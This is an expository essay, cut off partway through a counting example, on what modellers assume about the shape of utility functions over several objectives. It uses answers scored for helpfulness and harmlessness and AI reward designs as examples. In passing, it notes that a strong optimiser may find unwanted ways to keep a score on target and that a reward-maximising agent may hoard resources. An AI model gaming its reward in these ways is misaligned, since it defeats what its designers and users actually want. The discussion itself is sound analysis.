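# How much to assume about the shape of human utility functions over several objectives

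## What is a utility function over several objectives, and what does it mean to assume its shape?

In decision theory, a utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. If the person cares about only one thing, such as money, and every option is certain, any function that rises with money leads to the same choice. The choice of function matters much more when the person has several objectives. For example, someone who asks an AI system a question usually wants an answer that is both helpful and harmless, but an answer may be one without the other. Their utility function has to combine its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness into a single number. Hardly anyone can write down their own utility function, so modellers assume something about its shape, for instance that more is always better or that the contributions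 add up.

Each thing a person cares about is an objective, and a score measures it. An option's outcome vector is the list of its scores, one per objective. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) set out to learn what people want from the rules that allocate donor hearts in the United States. Their objectives include how patients fare after a transplant, deaths on the waiting list, geographic ease and equity, and each score describes the whole allocation system rather than a single patient. Objectives need not be physical quantities. In the textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) allow a "good" to be any consideration the consumer has in mind, such as her partner's welfare.

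The feasible set contains all the outcome vectors that somebody could achieve. It depends on the world and not on the person's preferences, which the utility function describes, so it is useful to keep the two separate. Zilberstein and colleagues ask people to compare hypothetical outcome vectors that perhaps no allocation policy can reach. The utility function they learn this way remains usable when donor supply or clinical practice changes the feasible set.

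### Four answers to one question

Suppose a language model drafts four answers to a user's question, and each has a score from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

A might be a frank, detailed answer that would also serve someone with bad intentions, and C something close to a refusal.

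Comparing B with D requires almost no knowledge of the user, because B scores higher on both objectives. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so B dominates D. No answer dominates A, which has the highest helpfulness, or C, which has the highest harmlessness. No answer dominates B either, since A is less harmless and C is less helpful. A, B and C therefore make up the Pareto front, the set of feasible options that no other feasible option dominates.

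Dominance does not rank any of those three above another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that outcome vectors alone allow only a partial ordering, which a utility function turns into a total one.

A user who judges every answer by its lower score has the utility function min(helpfulness, harmlessness). Her utility is 2 for A, 5 for B, 2 for C and 4 for D, so she picks B. No weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, can reproduce that choice. With equal weights, A and C both get 5.5 and B gets 5. More generally, if helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness 1 − w, then A gets 2 + 7w, C gets 9 − 7w, and B gets 5 whatever w is. A beats B whenever w is above 3/7, C beats B whenever w is below 4/7, and every possible w satisfies at least one of these conditions.

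B cannot be the best option under a weighted sum with non-negative weights. The midpoint between A and C is (5.5, 5.5), which dominates B, and its value under a weighted sum is the average of A's and C's values. A or C must therefore score at least as high as the midpoint, and so higher than B. Specialists call an option supported if it is best for at least one weighted sum with non-negative weights, so B is unsupported even though no other option dominates it.

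Whether a weighted sum can pick the user's preferred answer depends as much on the feasible set as on the user. Had B scored (6, 6), equal weights would have picked it, and a modeller who wrongly assumed that she used a weighted sum would still have served her well. Eichfelder, Kugelmann and Yildirim (2026), in *Convexlikeness and Supportedness in Quadratic Multiobjective Optimization*, recall the general condition, stated here for scores rather than costs: weighted sums suffice to find the relevant trade-offs if the feasible set, enlarged by everything worse than its members, is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. With four separate answers, the enlarged set is shaped like a staircase, so it is not convex.

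### What the number presupposes

Anyone who writes down a utility function for a person assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, of any two options, she finds one at least as good as the other, with ties allowed. They are transitive if, whenever she finds B at least as good as D, and D at least as good as A, she also finds B at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, over a finite set of options, a utility function that reproduces the person's ranking exists if and only if her preferences meet both conditions.

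Both conditions have critics. A person might have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and many philosophers hold that rationality does not require her to have one. Methods for learning preferences can hide this lack of a view. In the comparison model of Zilberstein and colleagues, a person who sees two outcome vectors can prefer the first, prefer the second or find them equal. She cannot answer that she is unable to compare them, so the model assumes completeness.

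Preferences may not be transitive, because different features may stand out in different comparisons. A buyer might focus on speed when comparing one pair of cars, safety with the next pair and beauty with the last. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences would accept two free swaps and then pay to get back to the option she started with. This seems a fairly strong argument against acting on circular preferences, but a weaker argument that real people never have them.

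With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of lexicographic preferences, in which one objective has absolute priority and the other only breaks exact ties. Whether a shape fits a person with such preferences can depend on how finely the scores are graded. Suppose a user puts harmlessness first and helpfulness second. If the scores can take any value between 0 and 10, no utility function represents her preferences. If they must be whole numbers in that range, the weighted sum 11 × harmlessness + helpfulness ranks every answer as she does.

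### Rankings and sizes

The utility functions in that theorem represent only the order of a person's preferences, so economists call them ordinal. Any transformation that keeps the order gives an equally good utility function for the same person. If h is the helpfulness score and s is the harmlessness score, the user who judges by the lower score ranks the four answers the same way whether the modeller writes min(h, s) or its cube.

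The two functions agree on every sure choice, but they can disagree about gambles. Suppose she can have either D for certain or a coin flip between A and B, and she picks the option with the higher average utility. Under min(h, s), the flip is worth (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and D is worth 4, so she picks D. Under the cube, the flip is worth (8 + 125)/2 = 66.5 and D is worth 64, so she picks the flip. Predicting her choices between gambles therefore requires a cardinal utility function, in which the sizes of the differences between utilities matter as well as their order.

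The standard way to measure those sizes is with gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The modeller may choose only the zero and the unit of the scale, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be assigned 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5. Some assumptions about shape concern only the ranking, while others concern the sizes, and people who argue about them do not always say which kind they mean.

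### Six shapes

Here x and y are outcome vectors, xᵢ is the score of x on objective i, u is the utility function, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

A utility function is monotone if it never falls when one score rises and the others stay fixed: u(x) ≥ u(y) whenever xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i. For example, adding five days' holiday to a job offer at the same pay doesn't make the offer worse. The function is strictly monotone if it always rises in such a case. The user who judges by the lower score is monotone but not strictly so, because going from (5, 5) to (5, 9) gains her nothing. No monotone user prefers D to B. The assumption is mild, but it fails for someone who likes a certain amount of sugar in her coffee and no more.

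Continuity means that small changes in the scores make only small changes in utility. Formally, if a sequence of outcome vectors approaches x, their utilities approach u(x). For example, a tenant's utility from a flat does not jump when the rent changes by a penny. Continuity fails for an exam with a pass mark, because utility jumps at that mark. It also fails for a consumer whom Osborne and Rubinstein describe, who cares only about the first good until she has more than ten units of it, and then only about the second. She has a threshold utility, which requires some objective to reach a minimum before others count.

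Quasi-concavity expresses a taste for balance, or at least no distaste for it. A mixture of two outcome vectors is never worse than the worse of the two: u(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ min{u(x), u(y)}. Someone who likes a large flat far from work exactly as much as a small one nearby would then be at least as happy with a medium flat at a middling distance. Somebody hiring a specialist may feel the opposite, and prefer either of two lopsided candidates to one who is mediocre at everything. (Economists usually speak of "convex preferences" here, which describes the same people and confuses almost everyone.)

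A concave utility satisfies a stronger inequality, u(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λu(x) + (1 − λ)u(y), so a mixture of two options has at least the weighted average of their utilities. Diminishing returns are the familiar case, where the second slice of pizza adds less than the first. Concavity depends on the sizes of utility differences as well as the ranking of options. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that min{x₁, x₂} is concave and its square is not, although both rank all options identically. Any rescaling that preserves the ranking also preserves quasi-concavity and monotonicity.

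An additive utility is a sum of terms, one per objective: u(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … . Each term may be curved. Decathlon scoring is additive because each event has its own scoring table, and the points for one event don't depend on the results in the others. The utility of left and right shoes is not additive, because the value of another left shoe depends on how many right shoes there are.

Finally, a linear utility is a weighted sum, u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the weights here are at least zero. For example, the value of a basket of goods at fixed market prices is linear, so one more kilo of copper adds the same value however much copper or zinc the basket already holds.

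### How the shapes relate

These assumptions can't all be ranked in a single order from weak to strong. Linearity with non-negative weights implies all the others. Concavity implies quasi-concavity, and it also implies continuity, except possibly at the edge of the scale. Additivity and concavity can each hold without the other. Monotonicity implies none of the other five, and only linearity with non-negative weights implies it.

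Six utility functions, applied to the four answers, show the combinations. All six are monotone, and all but the last are continuous.

| Utility | A | B | C | D | Best | Quasi-concave | Concave | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½h + ½s | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | A and C | yes | yes | yes |
| √h + √s | 4.41 | 4.47 | 4.41 | 4 | B | yes | yes | yes |
| min(h, s) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | B | yes | yes | no |
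| h × s | 18 | 25 | 18 | 16 | B | yes | no | no |
| h² + s² | 85 | 50 | 85 | 32 | A and C | no | no | yes |
| s if s < 4, otherwise 10 + h | 2 | 15 | 12 | 14 | B | yes | no | no |

The row of square roots is perhaps the most useful. It is a sum, and B scores highest, so B fails to win under a weighted sum because the terms are linear, not because they are added. The row of squares is also a sum, but its terms have increasing returns, so it favours the extremes.

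No rescaling can turn min(h, s) into a sum. The vectors (5, 5), (5, 9) and (9, 5) all tie, so in a sum, going from 5 to 9 on either objective would add nothing. Then (9, 9) would also tie with (5, 5), but its minimum is higher.

Assuming that a utility function is both additive and quasi-concave comes close to assuming that it is concave. *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications* (Lara, 2026) starts from a theorem by the economists Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans. With signs flipped to turn costs into utilities, the theorem implies that at most one term of an additive, quasi-concave utility function can be non-concave.

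*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used the product h × s to train GPT-5 on safety-related prompts. A reward model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), and the reward was the two scores multiplied together. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. No weighted sum with a positive weight on helpfulness can guarantee this. When both scores are above zero, log h + log s is additive and ranks answers the same way as the product. But this kind of training pushes up the average reward over many sampled answers, which depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, so using the logarithm would change the training target. The developer chose this utility function, so its use isn't evidence about what users want.

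### Assuming a family

So far we have considered one user with one utility function. A company whose model serves millions of people knows few of their utility functions, and a hospital system does not know in advance what its next set of stakeholders will value. The modeller can still assume a shape, which means choosing a family of utility functions and supposing that every user's function belongs to it. For example, assuming that utility is concave means assuming that every user's utility function is concave, though the functions may differ between users.

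The family determines which options are worth keeping. Hayes and colleagues define the undominated set as the options that are best for at least one utility function in the family. If the family contains all strictly monotone functions, the modeller has to keep A, B and C. If it contains only functions that are strictly monotone, additive and concave, the modeller still has to keep all three, because the family includes the utility function of the user with the square roots. If it contains only weighted sums, the modeller drops B, and the user who judges by the lower score never sees the option she would have chosen.

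Modellers choose families of utility functions for different kinds of reasons. Some reasons come from the setting. Hayes and colleagues note that if all objectives are quantities of goods to buy or sell on an open market, utility will typically be linear, because prices are. Other reasons are computational. Zilberstein and colleagues begin by assuming that each stakeholder's utility is monotone, prove that the whole monotone family is intractable in the worst case, and then restrict themselves to linear utilities, which they call the most prevalent class in the literature. Modellers also choose families that make the analysis easier. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), on systems that learn by trying options with unknown payoffs, models preferences by functions that are monotone, concave and Lipschitz, a strict form of continuity that caps how fast utility can change as the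 scores change. The stated reason is that these conditions "enable stable aggregation and regret analysis". That may be a good reason to study the family, but it isn't evidence that users' utility functions belong to it. Even the Lipschitz condition, which looks mild, excludes anyone whose utility is √h + √s on a scale that starts at zero, because the square root is infinitely steep there.

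## Why assume only that more is better, and when does even that fail?

Of the six shapes, monotonicity comes closest to following from the definitions alone. An objective is something the person cares about, and its score should rise when she gets more of it. If a higher score left her worse off while nothing else changed, the modeller probably measured the wrong thing. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls strict monotonicity "quite a minimal constraint" and finds it hard to think of a violation that doesn't rely on "a highly unnatural notion of reward". Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, defend the weak version similarly, arguing that more reward on one objective should not lower a user's utility if it doesn't reduce the reward on another.

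This argument applies to ideal scores, but modellers rarely have those. They have quantities such as a thermometer reading, a count of apples or the output of a reward model. Whether people always prefer higher values of these quantities is a factual question, and sometimes they don't.

### One assumption for many users

Suppose a developer serves a million people and doesn't know how any of them trades helpfulness against harmlessness. If they all have monotone utilities, the developer can still delete answer D, because B dominates it.

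*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the best policy for any strictly monotone utility lies on the Pareto front. If it didn't, some other policy would be at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Strict monotonicity would give that policy a higher utility, so the original policy would not be the best.

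The proof doesn't depend on how the person trades one objective against another, so it covers someone who weights helpfulness a hundred times as heavily as harmlessness, or the reverse. It also covers people whose preferences change. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) describes a commuter in a self-driving car who wants a high level of comfort before any extra speed, until an emergency makes her accept a rougher ride. Her utility function is monotone both before and during the emergency, so she never needs a ride that is slower and less comfortable than another available one.

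A medical example shows how far this can go. In brachytherapy, clinicians treat a tumour with radiation from a source placed close to it, and they have to balance the dose to the tumour against the exposure of healthy organs nearby. They tend to think in desired targets and strict limits, but nobody knows their exact trade-offs. Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, ask the clinician for a monotone, bounded utility for each objective separately, and leave open how she combines them. Their method then looks for a small set of plans C that holds up under the least favourable trade-off λ:

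maximise over C: the minimum over λ of (best utility in C) / (best utility among all plans).

A ratio of 0.99 would mean that no trade-off in the set under consideration costs the clinician more than 1% of the utility she could have had. In their tests outside brachytherapy, five options captured over 99% of the utility of the full set of options they had sampled. For one real cervical cancer case, the short list included a plan that Pareto-dominated the scores of the actual clinical plan. Any clinician whose utility is monotone in those scores should find the new plan at least as good, whatever her trade-offs are. (She may of course care about something that the scores leave out.)

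### Too narrow or too wide

A modeller who is unsure which family of utility functions to assume can choose one that is too narrow or too wide, and the two errors have different consequences.

If the assumed family of utility functions is too narrow, some users lose their best option, as the user who judges by the lower score loses B when a developer assumes weighted sums. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives a similar example, in which the owner of mining equipment can send it to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. She prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but that site is not the best choice under any weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues expect real users to have non-linear preferences in general, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which is about aligning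 AI systems with diverse stakeholders, gives this as a reason why researchers often use monotone non-linear utilities instead.

If the family of utility functions is too wide, the modeller keeps options that nobody wants. With four answers, this means keeping one unnecessary answer, B, which is hardly a problem. It becomes a problem with more objectives. If 1,000 options have independent random scores, an average of about 7 lie on the Pareto front with two objectives, 29 with three and 157 with five. Teoh and colleagues warn that the full set can become too large to learn.

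A wide family of utility functions also makes each piece of data less informative. Suppose a user picks A, with scores (9, 2), over C, with (2, 9), where the first score is helpfulness. If the modeller assumes she uses a weighted sum, her weight on helpfulness must be above one half. She must then also prefer (8, 3) to (3, 8), and the more helpful option in every other mirror-image pair. If the modeller assumes only monotonicity, her choice implies little more than that anything at least as good as A on both scores beats anything no better than C on both.

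A family that is too wide is easier to notice and correct than one that is too narrow. The developer can see that the list is long and ask more questions to shorten it. With a family that is too narrow, a user who never sees B cannot ask for it, and her choices between A and C will look consistent with a weighted sum. This seems a good reason to start with a wide family and narrow it only when there is evidence to support that. It isn't decisive, because people choose less well when they have too many options, which is partly why Chen and colleagues limit the number of plans.

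### Weak and strict monotonicity

Papers often describe utility as "monotonically increasing" without specifying whether it must rise with each score or merely never fall. The assumption excludes different people depending on which is meant.

| Person | Utility | Weakly monotone | Strictly monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts harmlessness first, with helpfulness as a tie-breaker (whole-number scores) | 11s + h | yes | yes |
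| Judges by the lowest score | min(h, s) | yes | no |
| Has enough helpfulness at 7 | min(h, 7) + s | yes | no |
| Doesn't care about helpfulness | s | yes | no |
| Wants helpfulness to be exactly 7 | −\|h − 7\| + s | no | no |

Strict monotonicity excludes quite ordinary people, including anyone who is satiated. Weak monotonicity excludes only those who are actually worse off with more.

Authors sometimes define one version and describe the other. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives the weak definition but explains it as "we always want more of each objective", which is not true of the satiated person. Deschamps and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and are weakly monotone, and say that this loses no generality. Fixing the scale loses none, at least for bounded utilities, but assuming monotonicity excludes the person in the last row. *Divide and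 Conquer* (2024), a paper on learning Pareto fronts, uses "strictly increasing" for functions that need to rise only when *every* score rises, a condition met by everyone in the table except the last person.

The weak version is nearly as useful as the strict one for deciding what to delete. A weakly monotone user may be indifferent between B and D, but she can't prefer D, so she loses nothing if D is deleted. However, an optimiser working for her may choose badly among ties. If she judges by the lowest score, (5, 5) and (5, 9) are equally good to her, and the optimiser might return either. Adding a very small weighted sum breaks the tie. Under min(h, s) + 0.01(h + s), the two vectors have values of 5.10 and 5.14. With whole-number scores up to 10, the extra term never exceeds 0.2, so it can't overturn a difference in the lowest score.

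### Setpoints

For some quantities, both too little and too much do harm. Body temperature is the standard example, and food is another. Biologists call the ideal level a setpoint.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build a theory of animal motivation on this idea. If hᵢ is the current level of physiological variable i and hᵢ* is its setpoint, the animal's drive is

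D(h) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants. The reward from an outcome that changes the levels by k is the reduction in drive:

r = D(h) − D(h + k).

Keramati and Gutkin need n > m > 1 to fit several known patterns of animal behaviour. With n = 3 and m = 2, an animal that is 4 units short of food has a drive of √64 = 8. Eating 4 units reduces the drive to zero, for a reward of 8. Eating 8 units leaves the animal 4 units over its setpoint, so its drive is still 8 and the reward is zero. Eating 13 units leaves it 9 over, with a drive of 27 and a reward of −19. The formula also makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. The reward for eating one unit is 2.8 if the animal is 4 short and 1 if it is 1 short.

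An older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reproduce in simulation shows animals behaving roughly this way. Each day, experimenters gave the animals a distinctive cue and then injected them with ethanol, which cools the body. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared as the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue came. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Warming up helped the animals only when a drop was coming, so "warmer is better" doesn't describe what was good for them.

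Satiation is consistent with weak monotonicity, the assumption that more is never worse, but a setpoint is not, because overshooting it is also bad. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, point out that a well-fed agent would not try to make itself hungry again. They therefore offer a second utility that counts only shortfalls, Σᵢ αᵢ min(xᵢ, 0), where xᵢ is the level of variable i minus its target. With positive weights αᵢ this is weakly monotone, because exceeding the target does not reduce utility. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, likewise argue that a biological drive is less a quantity to maximise than a minimum to satisfy, since physiological variables have lethal limits. Weak monotonicity holds if the only limit is a lower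 one, but it fails for variables such as temperature, which have lethal limits on both sides.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a non-monotone utility on purpose, as a safety measure. They worry that an agent which always wants more reward will cause side effects, for example by gathering more of a resource than it needs and leaving too little for other agents. With several objectives, a designer can make the agent turn to something else once it has enough of one. With a single objective there is nothing else to turn to, and a utility that merely rises more slowly still rewards taking more. Their proposal is a utility that falls after a target ω:

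u = −|ω − total reward|.

With a target of 3, collecting 3 units is worth 0, collecting 2 is worth −1 and collecting 10 is worth −7. A utility that stayed flat above 3 would give the agent no reason to collect more, but no reason to stop either.

Preferences in this example may still be monotone. The eleventh unit is bad because another agent needed it, so if the modeller added "resources left for others" as a second objective, more of each could be better again. When more of something is better only up to a point, that is often a sign that the model is missing an objective.

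### Replacing a score by its distance from the target

Modellers usually handle a setpoint by changing the score. Instead of temperature, they record closeness to 37°C, −|temperature − 37|. The person's preferences haven't changed, but her utility always increases with the new score, so the arguments about dominance apply again.

An agent can be trained to aim for a specific amount of something. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that collects apples under the utility −|x|, where x starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple. The best policy is to collect exactly three, and changing the starting value changes that number. They also trained a single agent to reach different scores on request in the video game Pong. However, a strong optimiser may also find unwanted ways to keep a score on target.

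If overshooting is worse than undershooting, or the target is a range, a single distance from the target is not enough. Ávila Pires and colleagues handle a target range by copying the score and penalising one copy for falling below the range and the other for rising above it. This gives two objectives, less shortfall and less excess, which different users can weight differently.

The repair works only if the modeller knows the target and users share it. If one person wants one spoonful of sugar in their coffee and another wants three, closeness to one spoonful is a monotone objective only for the first person. The modeller can measure closeness to each person's target, but then the same cup has a different outcome vector for each drinker, and one cup may no longer dominate another for everybody. The length of an AI system's answers raises the same difficulty, since some preference data favour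 longer answers and some favour shorter ones.

### When the direction depends on another objective

Helpfulness looks like a safe case for monotonicity until the request is for help with a crime. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, build this into a reward. Their method trains a language model to reason about risks before answering. The model explores many lines of reasoning and rates its own final answers for helpfulness H and safety S, both between −1 and 1, with S above zero for safe answers. The reward is

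R = S·H + 2S.

They require that any safe answer beats any unsafe one, and that helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one. Both follow from writing the formula as R = S(H + 2). Since H + 2 lies between 1 and 3, R has the same sign as S, so every safe answer has a positive reward and every unsafe one a negative reward. The slope of R in H is S, which is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. The slope in S is H + 2, which is always positive, so the reward is monotone in safety but not in helpfulness.

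Suppose two answers to a request for weapon instructions both have S = −0.5. The vague answer has H = 0 and a reward of −1, while the detailed one has H = 1 and a reward of −1.5. The detailed answer Pareto-dominates the vague one on S and H but gets the lower reward, and most people would presumably agree that it should. A developer who deleted dominated answers would therefore delete the vague answer and keep the worse one.

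Zhang and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with their full method scored 0.88 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, 0.15 above the best competing method. The method also changes how the model reasons and what data it trains on, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of the reversed sign itself.

The best H is 1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one, so measuring distance from a single target does not help here. No re-scoring of helpfulness alone can work. Take two levels of helpfulness, one higher than the other. If the new score ranks the higher level at least as high as the lower one, a monotone utility can't penalise the extra helpfulness in unsafe answers. If the new score ranks the higher level below the lower one, a monotone utility can't reward that extra helpfulness in safe answers.

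The modeller has to split helpfulness into two objectives. Let a be the help in a safe answer, equal to H + 1 if S > 0 and zero otherwise. Let b be the help given to a harmful request, equal to H + 1 if S < 0 and zero otherwise. Then

R = S + |S|(a − b),

which is exactly the same reward as before. Among the vectors that answers can actually have, it rises with safety, rises with a and falls with b. If the third score is −b, more is better on all three objectives. The vague answer, with b = 1, now dominates the detailed one, with b = 2.

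OpenAI's safe-completion training, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, avoids the problem by defining the scores differently. Yuan and colleagues count indirect as well as direct help, so a clear refusal that offers safe alternatives can score high on helpfulness. Under their updated policy on illicit behaviour, the safety score also depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so dangerous detail reduces it. The product then never falls when either score rises. It still treats partly unsafe answers differently from Zhang and colleagues' reward in STAIR. At a safety score of 0.2, raising helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.9 raises OpenAI's reward from 0.04 to 0.18, whereas in STAIR more help always lowers the reward of an answer rated unsafe.

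A modeller who can choose the objectives freely can make any utility function monotone by using the utility itself as the only objective. So the assumption that more is better restricts the utility function only once the objectives are fixed.

### Accidental reversals

Sometimes a reward falls when a score rises although nobody wanted it to. Rules that switch from one formula to another are especially prone to this, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier generation of its language models, contains an example. Meta had one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, and combined their scores as follows:

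- If the prompt had a tag marking it as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, the rule switches to helpfulness and the reward drops to 0.05. A gain in safety, however small, lowers the reward whenever it takes the safety score past 0.15 and the helpfulness score is below the old safety score.

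The drop in this combined score can never exceed 0.15, but Meta transformed the score before training on it. One step was the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. It turns the drop from 0.14 to 0.05 into a drop from about −1.8 to −2.9. If the helpfulness score were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the logit would fall from about −1.8 to −6.9.

This probably did little damage, since it affects only answers that are both very unhelpful and close to the safety threshold, and the paper reports no problem from it. The next generation also dropped the rule. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no such formula.

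Anyone who writes a rule of this kind can check that the lowest possible reward just above the threshold is at least as high as the highest possible reward just below it. The threshold utility from the six earlier examples, "s if s < 4, otherwise 10 + h", passes because of the 10. Without it, the utility of an answer with no helpfulness would fall from almost 4 to 0 as its harmlessness reached 4. Meta's rule for untagged prompts would pass if the reward above the threshold were 0.15 + 0.85 × helpfulness. The reward for the answer in the example would then rise from 0.14 to about 0.19 as the answer became safer.

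## What does it rule out to treat utility as a sum?

Monotonicity fixes the direction utility moves when a score rises, but not how far it moves or how the scores combine. Modellers who need to know more usually assume that the scores' contributions add up. Wakker (1988) calls this the simplest and most common way to combine several attributes in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. The terms can be curved, but if v₁ is the term for helpfulness, raising helpfulness from 4 to 6 always adds v₁(6) − v₁(4), whether the answer is harmless or dangerous.

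### Preferential independence

For choices without risk, a utility function represents only a ranking, so a test of additivity can use only rankings. If two options have the same scores on some objectives, the terms for those objectives cancel in a sum, so the shared scores can't affect which option the person prefers. Preferences are preferentially independent if shared scores never affect the person's preference, whichever objectives those scores are on.

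Suppose a user cares about the accuracy, detail and speed of an answer. Detail is worth little to her if it is wrong, so her utility is accuracy × detail + 5 × speed. She can have a slow, detailed answer (detail 8, speed 3) or a quick, brief one (detail 3, speed 8). If both have an accuracy of 9, the detailed answer has the higher utility (87 against 67). If both have an accuracy of 2, the brief one does (46 against 31). Her utility is monotone, but no sum of separate functions of the three scores can rank answers as she does, because her preference between these two depends on the accuracy they share.

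Accuracy and detail are complements for this user, meaning that more of one makes a gain in the other more valuable. Substitutes work the opposite way. For instance, if a diagram and a worked example explain the same point, someone who has a good diagram gains little from the example.

*Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a textbook chapter by Bouyssou and Pirlot, describes independence as an almost universal assumption in multi-criteria decision making, then gives easy counterexamples. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Someone who prefers pizza to steak may still prefer pizza today and steak tomorrow to pizza on both days. The chapter reports that many authors blame such failures on a poor choice of objectives, and would add variety to the list. The same repair works for the user above. If the modeller replaces detail with "accurate detail", defined as accuracy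 × detail, the user's utility is a sum again, because the interaction is now in the score instead of the utility function. This seems right, but the modeller has to know about the interaction already, and somebody has to measure the new objective.

### Debreu's theorem

Every additive utility function gives preferentially independent preferences. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), Gérard Debreu worked out when the reverse is true. Wakker proves a version that assumes each score can vary without gaps, every combination of scores is possible, and at least three objectives matter to the person. Under these assumptions, a continuous additive utility function represents her preferences if and only if they are complete, transitive, continuous and preferentially independent.

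Bouyssou and Pirlot compare the idea behind such theorems to building a ruler. The modeller picks a step on one objective, say from 3 to 4 on speed, and asks how much extra detail would make up for losing it. Suppose the user says that going from 3 to 5 on detail would exactly make up for it. The modeller then asks the same question starting from a detail of 5, and the user says 8. The steps from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 8 are therefore worth the same to her, and repeating the question marks off the whole detail scale in equal steps of utility. Because of independence, the marks stay in place when the other objectives change. The modeller can choose only the unit, which all the terms share, and a zero for each term.

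With only two objectives, independence demands very little. It requires that the person's ranking of helpfulness levels doesn't depend on harmlessness, and vice versa, which is true of everyone with a strictly monotone utility. The theorem for two objectives therefore needs another assumption, called the Thomsen condition. Let a, b and c be levels of the first objective, let p, q and r be levels of the second, and let ~ mean that she is indifferent. The condition is:

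if (a, q) ~ (b, p) and (b, r) ~ (c, q), then (a, r) ~ (c, p).

Any sum satisfies it. Adding the two equalities puts v₁(b) and v₂(q) on both sides, where they cancel, and what remains is the conclusion.

Treating utility as a sum can rule out a user who likes both objectives but gives a bonus for balance. Suppose her utility is h + s + min(h, s), where h is helpfulness and s is harmlessness. She is indifferent between (4, 0) and (2, 1), which both have utility 4, and between (2, 4) and (8, 0), which both have utility 8. If her utility were a function of h plus a function of s, these indifferences would imply that she is also indifferent between (4, 4) and (8, 1), but their utilities are 12 and 10.

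Real scores often come in a few coarse grades, which violates the assumption that they vary without gaps. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* relaxes this assumption by showing that only two or three of the objectives need finely graded scores, depending on which cancellation condition the modeller assumes.

### Counting the rankings

When every score has only a few levels, we can count exactly how many rankings each assumption allows. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have three levels, 0, 1 and 2, and a user ranks the nine combinations without ties. We write each combination as two digits, helpfulness first, so 10 means helpfulness 1 and harmlessness 0.

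There are 9! = 362,880 ways to rank nine things. A strictly monotone ranking corresponds to writing the numbers 1 to 9 in a 3 × 3 grid so that they increase along every row and down every column. Mathematicians call such a grid a standard Young tableau, and count them with the hook-length formula. The hook of a cell consists of the cell itself, the cells to its right and the cells below it. In this grid the hooks have the following lengths:

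| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

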